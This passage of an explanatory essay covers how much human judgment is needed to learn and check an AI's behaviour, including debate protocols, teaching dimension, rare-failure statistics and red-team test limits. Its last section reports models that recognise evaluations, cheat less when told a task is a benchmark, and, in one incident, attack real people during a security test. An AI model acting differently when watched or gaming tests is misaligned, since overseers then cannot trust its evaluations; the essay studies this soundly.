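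Comparisons also help only if near misses look better than other failures. Habryka's counterexample was reversing a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that an almost correct guess looks as wrong as any other. Comparing two wrong guesses then doesn't show which is closer. Steinhardt thought few machine learning problems are like this.

Another commenter, JBlack, raised the problem of harmful plans that the judge approves by mistake. If this happens once in a million plans, and one plan in ten billion is good, mistaken approvals outnumber correct ones by 10,000 to 1. Steinhardt answered that the judge can double-check. A second check with independent errors would leave about 100 good plans for each bad one, but JBlack pointed out that repeated checks are not independent.

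### Rankings and faulty steps

If the editor ranks K drafts, she chooses among K! possible orders, where K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1, so her ranking can provide up to log₂(K!) bits. If she spends most of her time reading, the useful measure is bits per draft.

| Judgment | Drafts read | Most bits it can carry | Bits per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
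| Rank four | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Rank nine | 9 | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| Point to the first bad step of 20, or to none | 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A yes or no judgment provides a full bit of information only if about half of the drafts are acceptable, so comparisons are better for a learner whose drafts nearly all fail. Ranking four plans at a time would cut the time needed to collect 1,000 bits from ten years to a little over four.

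A ranking of four drafts also settles six pairs, but it carries at most 4.6 bits, because only 24 of the 64 ways to answer six separate comparisons form a consistent order. If two of the drafts are equally good and the other two equally bad, the editor's ranking reveals only which two are better, which is 2.6 bits. The other two bits come from ordering the equal drafts at random.

The value of pointing to a faulty step depends on how often the model gets each step right. Take the earlier example of an attempt with 20 steps that must all be right:

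| Chance that each step is right | Pass or fail | Position of the first bad step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.94 bits | 3.7 bits |
| 50% | 0.00002 bits | 2 bits |

In the second case, the position carries about 100,000 times as much information as the verdict. The learner learns that every step before the fault was right, so it can keep those steps and work on the next one instead of waiting for a fully correct attempt. Pointing to the fault therefore helps most in the situation that worried Habryka, as long as the judge can recognise a good step in a bad plan.

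Mistakes lose a smaller share of the information when the judge names the first bad step than when the judge answers yes or no, because the wrong answers are spread over many steps while the right ones all name the same step. Suppose the first bad step is equally likely to be any of the 20, and the judge names the wrong one a quarter of the time, choosing at random among the others. The answer still carries 2.4 of its 4.3 bits, while a yes or no with the same error rate carries only 0.19 of its one bit.

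A more detailed question is worth asking if it increases the information by a larger factor than the time. Whitfill and Slocum's payment questions, for example, took only about 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons. Narrower questions can also reduce errors. Based on the agreement rates above, a verdict on one specific criterion carried up to 0.99 of a bit, while a comparison of two whole pieces of professional work carried 0.33. But narrow questions can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

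### What a written instruction can settle

The editor could simply write, "Follow style guide B." If the assistant had considered all 1,048,576 lists equally likely, those four words would give it 20 bits. The instruction can be this short because the editor and the assistant both already know the guide, and it would be useless to an assistant that had never seen it. The assistant learned the guide's details from published text, which took none of the editor's time.

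Language models know much of this shared background, so instructions are an easy way to start, but they rarely cover every case. Given the instruction "Spell out numbers below ten", it's still unclear how to write a 7% rise, a child aged 7 or a score of 3–2. Each case needs a further answer from the editor, who may not have thought about any of them until she sees an example.

Questions work well for filling such gaps. Suppose the editor writes a page of general advice, and after reading it the assistant is 90% sure of each of the 20 settings, independently. If it stopped there, it would have the whole list right only 12% of the time. Each guess has a one in ten chance of being wrong, just as each of the easygoing editor's rules had a one in ten chance of being on, so the same method works. The page has supplied 10.6 of the 20 bits, leaving 9.4. The assistant asks whether several of its guesses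 are all correct, splits the groups she rejects, and settles the list with about ten questions.

The assistant should ask about sample sentences rather than repeat her words. If she writes "keep it formal", she will confirm that she wants formal articles even if she and the assistant understand "formal" differently.

### Debate between two AI systems

Some work takes hours to judge because it is long, even though each part is easy to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, which uses two AI systems to find the part worth checking. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a human decides which is right.

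Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of the argument the judge has to read. In their main method, called cross-examination, the debaters Alice and Bob dispute the result of a long calculation:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs.
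3. The judge looks at that step and its two inputs. If the step is wrong, Bob wins.

If Alice's final result is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so Bob can point to an error. He can't do this if she made no mistakes. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With a million steps that is 23 bits, 20 of which only give the location of the disputed step.

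Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on the whole input, and that choosing at random what to read hardly helps. For an input of a million bits, this minimum is about 20. They conclude that such an input takes about 20 queries however complex the problem, but their method needs more when the calculation is longer than the input. The number rises slowly, to 43 bits for a trillion steps.

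The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake, but real systems may not be able to. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can quickly build a false argument whose flaw its opponent can't find in any reasonable time.

### When Bob can't find the mistake

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for cases where Bob understands how the argument fits together but doesn't know which part is false. In the paper's example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that it is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

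Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 claims at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one. Alice then has to defend that claim in the same way, by breaking it into smaller claims. After a fixed number of levels, the human judges the single claim that is left.

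With three levels and 99 claims under each claim, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice reports the same two-thirds majority at every level, one run of the debate catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 0.26³, or about 1 in 59. Repeating the debate 174 times catches it 95% of the time, so the human makes 174 judgments instead of nearly a million.

The saving depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false claim could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50. Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*, or ρ. To calculate it, give each smaller claim a weight t of zero or more, chosen so that

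sum of t over B ≥ 1, for every set B of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion.

The smallest possible total weight is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, at least 17 must be wrong to change the result, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the probability is at least 1/ρ^d, so the debate needs on the order of ρ^d runs, times a logarithmic factor if the chance of failure must be very small. Alice loses at once if her argument's ρ exceeds an agreed limit.

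They also prove that no other method can do much better if the claims at the bottom are all different and the method can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. To be right 95% of the time, any such method needs at least 0.9ρ^d judgments, or 53 in the example. An argument in which all 99 claims must be true has a ρ of 99, so sampling saves no judgments. Many mathematical proofs and long plans also depend on every claim being true.

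The minimum includes both the judgments that Bob asks for and the one that decides the debate. If Bob had an accurate model of the editor's judgments, he could check many claims against it and bring her a single claim that he expected her to reject. She would then make only one judgment, but Bob might have to search the whole tree.

The theorem assumes that human judgments are fixed and correct, so repeating the debate causes problems when the judge makes mistakes. If the human wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has an 83% chance of losing at least one of 174 debates. The judge would have to recheck every rejection. Even without mistakes, 174 judgments of five minutes each take 14.5 hours, longer than the ten hours Habryka allowed for reading the whole plan. Debate saves human time here only if the tree is shallow, the last claims are very quick to judge, or Bob can find the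 flaw himself.

Experiments with language models, reviewed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), have had mixed results. In one, debate helped judges when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 took their place. In another, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Otherwise, asking a weaker model for the answer directly worked about as well. Training models by having them debate themselves raised judges' accuracy by about 4%. These models were much weaker than current ones, but the results show that we can't assume a debater will be able to find and explain the decisive flaw. Li and colleagues mention a more practical success in mathematics, where developers have trained models at scale by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

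Debate makes a verdict easier to reach, but the verdict carries no more information about what the person wants. If an editor learns through a debate that an article breaks one of her rules, the assistant still learns from her verdict only that the article fails, unless it also uses the step that decided the debate.

### How much people and AI systems must exchange to agree

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) sets limits on agreement between any number of people and AI systems. There are M objectives and N participants, who start with different priors and different private knowledge. For each objective, the world can be in one of D states, each with a score between 0 and 1. The participants exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected scores differ by at most e on every objective.

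Nayebi proves that some cases need at least on the order of

M N² log(1/e)

bits, however clever the participants are. He also gives a procedure that always succeeds within on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷ / (e²δ²)

messages. The lower bound grows with the number of objectives and participants, while the upper bound also grows in proportion to the number of states.

For one editor, one assistant and one objective, with e at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the lower bound is about 13 bits, ignoring constants. If the states are the editor's 1,048,576 possible lists, the upper bound is about nine million messages. Yet the assistant could identify her list with 20 direct questions. The upper bound shows that agreement is possible from very different starting points, but not that it has to take that long.

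Nayebi does prove a lower bound that grows with D, but only for a narrower class of procedures, in which the participants first construct a common prior in a particular way and no message changes their beliefs too abruptly. The bound is on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/e)), where ν is the distance between their priors. Suppose the editor thinks there is an 80% chance that readers prefer short articles and the assistant thinks 60%. The probabilities differ by 0.2 for each of the two states, so ν is 0.4. If the priors are the same, ν is zero and the term with D disappears. According to the paper's first version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), two participants with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δe²) messages (about 2,000 in this example), whatever the number of states.

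A large number of states is therefore a weak reason to expect slow agreement with a language model that has learned much of what people believe from their writing. But ν can be small even when the two sides disagree strongly about rare cases. If the editor and the assistant disagreed completely about how a one-in-a-million event would unfold, this would add at most about two millionths to the distance between their priors. Nayebi also warns that a limited number of samples will miss rare states with large losses, and recommends concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety.

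He also concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, because the number of bits required rises with the number of objectives. The formula supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For 1,000 objectives, one person and one AI system, it gives about 13,000 bits, which is small compared with the million comparisons in some preference datasets. The formula also describes the hardest cases. If a few principles determine many of the objectives, agreeing on those principles could take far fewer bits.

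The editor and the assistant can agree in this sense and both be wrong. If she never opens the footnotes and the assistant has learned to predict her verdicts, both may give a high score to an article with an invented citation.

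## Checking the learned behaviour and deciding when to stop

Suppose the assistant has finished asking and proposes a list in which only rules 3, 7 and 12 are on. Checking this list doesn't require searching the candidates, as finding it did, but it does require answers that together rule out every other list.

Four drafts are enough to check that the editor enforces only rules 3, 7 and 12 out of 20, if the editor makes no mistakes and the rules don't interact. The first draft follows those three rules and breaks the other 17. If the editor approves it, none of the 17 is enforced. The other three drafts each break just one of rules 3, 7 and 12, a different one each time, and each rejection confirms that the broken rule is enforced. Finding the list from scratch could take 20 verdicts.

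### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagine a teacher who knows the target and picks examples that single it out. The *teaching dimension* of a candidate set is the fewest answers needed to single out the hardest target in the set.

When the candidates are ordered, checking a cut-off takes far fewer verdicts than finding it. To confirm the longest sentence the editor accepts, the assistant needs her approval of that sentence and her rejection of the next longest. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, however many sentences there are. Finding the cut-off takes 10 verdicts for 1,000 sentences and 20 for a million.

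Checking a guess about what someone wants can also take as many answers as finding it. For example, the editor might want summary boxes on articles in one of 100 length ranges, or on none. Confirming that she never wants a box takes 100 answers, one for each range. Goldman and Kearns show that the possibility that she never wants one causes all the difficulty. If the assistant knew that she wanted boxes for exactly one range, one answer would confirm a correct guess.

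The editor's house rules fall between these extremes. Goldman and Kearns prove that checking a list with r rules switched on takes r + 1 verdicts on drafts, up to 20. Checking three rules takes 4 verdicts and checking ten takes 11, but with 19 or 20 rules on, checking the list takes as many verdicts as finding it. They also point out that finding a target never takes fewer answers than checking it, because any answers that identify the target also confirm it.

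Even a standard that fits in one sentence can take too many judgments to check. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that the teaching dimension can grow exponentially even for candidates with short formulas. For example, an editor with ten pairs of rules might approve any draft that follows at least one rule in each pair. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to follow exactly one rule in each pair, and she might make an exception for any one of them. The assistant would have to show her a draft of each kind to confirm that she makes no exceptions among them.

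Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, questioned the system instead of the judge, and wanted a test that a person could give to any robot, something like a driving test. In one simple grid world, two comparisons are enough for such a test. The robot must prefer reaching its goal to crossing more plain squares, and prefer plain squares to water. The proof assumes that the robot always pursues a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, no test gives certainty, because the robot may act differently the next time.

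### Checking with random drafts

A random check doesn't need a candidate set. The assistant writes drafts as it would in normal use, and the editor judges a random sample. If the assistant fails on a share e of all drafts, the chance that n random drafts contain no failure is (1 − e)^n, or about exp(−en) when e is small. For this chance to be at most 5%, en must be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So ruling out a failure rate above e with 95% confidence takes about

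n = 3/e

verdicts without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 verdicts. At two minutes each, they would take the editor 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out that when surgeons have seen no complications in n operations, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients in drug trials. If only 300 of the editor's 30,000 drafts are obituaries, finding no failures rules out a failure rate above 1% for obituaries, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all drafts.

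If one of the 30,000 drafts fails, the assistant can no longer rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. According to *First time seeing a rare event*, the plausible range after one failure in N cases runs from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N, which here is 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 6,400. To allow for one failure, the editor should plan for about 47,000 verdicts from the start.

The rule also works only if the editor notices every failure. If she overlooks half of them at random, she needs twice as many drafts. Reading more drafts won't help if she overlooks every failure of one kind, as with the footnotes.

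Language models add another difficulty because they can respond differently to the same prompt. A model that fails on a prompt 2% of the time has only a 6% chance of failing at least once in three attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that one model's estimated failure rates were near zero after a few attempts per prompt and settled at a higher level only after many more.

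*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean results, so AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that but far too small for rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. Some behaviours are so rare that it is not feasible to find them by questions alone.

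### Aiming at suspected failures

Suppose rule 9 says to print ships' names in italics, and only one draft in 10,000 names a ship. The editor wants the rule followed, but the assistant's list marks it as off. A random check needs 30,000 drafts for a 95% chance of finding the mistake. A single draft written with a ship's name in ordinary type would reveal it. The four-draft check would also reveal it, because its first draft breaks rule 9.

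A random sample of questions puts an upper bound on the total rate of failures, including kinds nobody has thought of, because each kind turns up as often as it does in normal work. Aimed questions don't provide this guarantee. If the editor also had an unlisted rule about ships, the assistant could pass every aimed test and still break that rule.

Sampling at random from a suspicious group keeps part of the guarantee. If all the failures fall in a known 1% of drafts, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 100 within that group, and 299 drafts are enough. But the editor would still have to know that the other 99% contain no failures, and checking that by random sampling would again take about 30,000 drafts.

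When testers try to provoke a failure and don't succeed, the strength of that evidence depends on how well their method distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a method provokes harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful attempt then provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. With random testing, it would take about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to get as much evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. If the method worked equally often on both models, an unsuccessful attempt would provide no evidence.

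Testers can also divide a rare event into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that could do harm only by completing four steps in order. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. If each step had a 9% chance of success, the chance of completing all four in a row would be only about 6 in 100,000. The 40 results therefore support the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. But the figure of 169 holds only if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support the claim for only 10 attempts. The claim also assumes that the agent is no more likely to complete a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

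### Three stopping rules

The assistant could stop when all the remaining candidates agree on every case that matters, which it can check without asking the editor anything. If two lists remain and they differ only on rule 9, they disagree on at most one draft in 10,000. A magazine that publishes 500 articles a year would see such a draft at most about once every 20 years. Because rule 9 is about italics, the assistant can reasonably stop there, but one more question would be well worth asking if the rule protected the names of crime victims.

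Brown and colleagues use a similar idea when they leave out comparisons whose two options differ too little in value to matter. In their driving simulation, tests built from more than 50 answers by a simulated person were hardly more accurate than tests built from 50. This stopping rule can fail if the candidate set doesn't include the target or if an earlier answer was wrong. With greedy halving, one wrong answer can remove the target, and the remaining lists may then agree but all be wrong.

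Correctly predicting the editor's answers is a weak test of whether the assistant can stop asking. An assistant that is wrong only about rule 9 has a 90% chance of predicting 1,000 verdicts on random drafts without a mistake. Correct predictions about drafts the assistant chose itself are even weaker evidence, because it may have chosen only cases it understands. If the editor answers a quarter of questions wrongly at random, even an assistant that knows her list perfectly will predict only 75% of her answers. The assistant should therefore compare its accuracy with her consistency rather than wait for perfect predictions.

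Waiting for a long run of correct predictions creates another problem, because an assistant that still makes mistakes will eventually produce such a run. An assistant that fails on 1% of drafts has only a 5% chance of getting every draft right in a fixed test of 299. If testing continues until it gets 299 in a row, it will pass after about 1,900 drafts on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note more generally that a rule chosen after seeing some answers needs its own calculation of the risk of error. For the same reason, a developer who corrects a failure found in a check should use new cases for the next check.

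The assistant could instead stop when its error bound is within a tolerance that the editor set in advance. The table shows what different tolerances mean for rule 9.

| Failure rate ruled out | Clean random drafts | Editor's time | Chance that no draft names a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 5% |

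With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the assistant will probably stop without discovering its mistake about ships. The bound is still correct, because the mistake affects too few drafts to exceed the tolerance. But the bound counts every failure equally, so it is a poor guide when the rarest failures do the most harm. It also applies only to the mix of articles in the sample. If the magazine started a sailing supplement in which half the articles named a ship, the failure rate there would be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10,000.

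The number of clean drafts needed also depends on which bound the developer uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which it acknowledges can greatly overestimate the true failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with that inequality would take about 150 million clean drafts instead of 30,000. Any such bound can also be wrong, with whatever probability the developer chose to accept.

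The editor could sensibly use the four aimed drafts to confirm the list, then check as many random drafts as she can for problems that nobody listed.

### Systems that behave differently under test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a check as in normal use, which may not hold if the system can recognise a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

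A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and never in normal use, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 4% of 30,000 clean verdicts, or 1,200, would then provide information about normal use. They would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. This is a pessimistic case, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

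Measurements of how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being tested are still limited. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. But cheema criticises the company for saying little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

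*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tempted the related model Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat on a task. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

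Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Stating only that a task was a test made no significant difference. Stating the test's correct objective improved the results substantially, and stating a wrong one made them substantially worse. This may explain why the sentence in peralice's experiment, which described what the benchmark measured, had an effect.

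Failures in a test deserve more weight than passes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during an AISI security test. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed everything was simulated.

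The editor can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of the articles that the assistant prepares for publication, as long as the assistant can't tell which ones she will check. This is harder with an AI agent whose actions take effect immediately, because a check may find a failure only after the harm is done.
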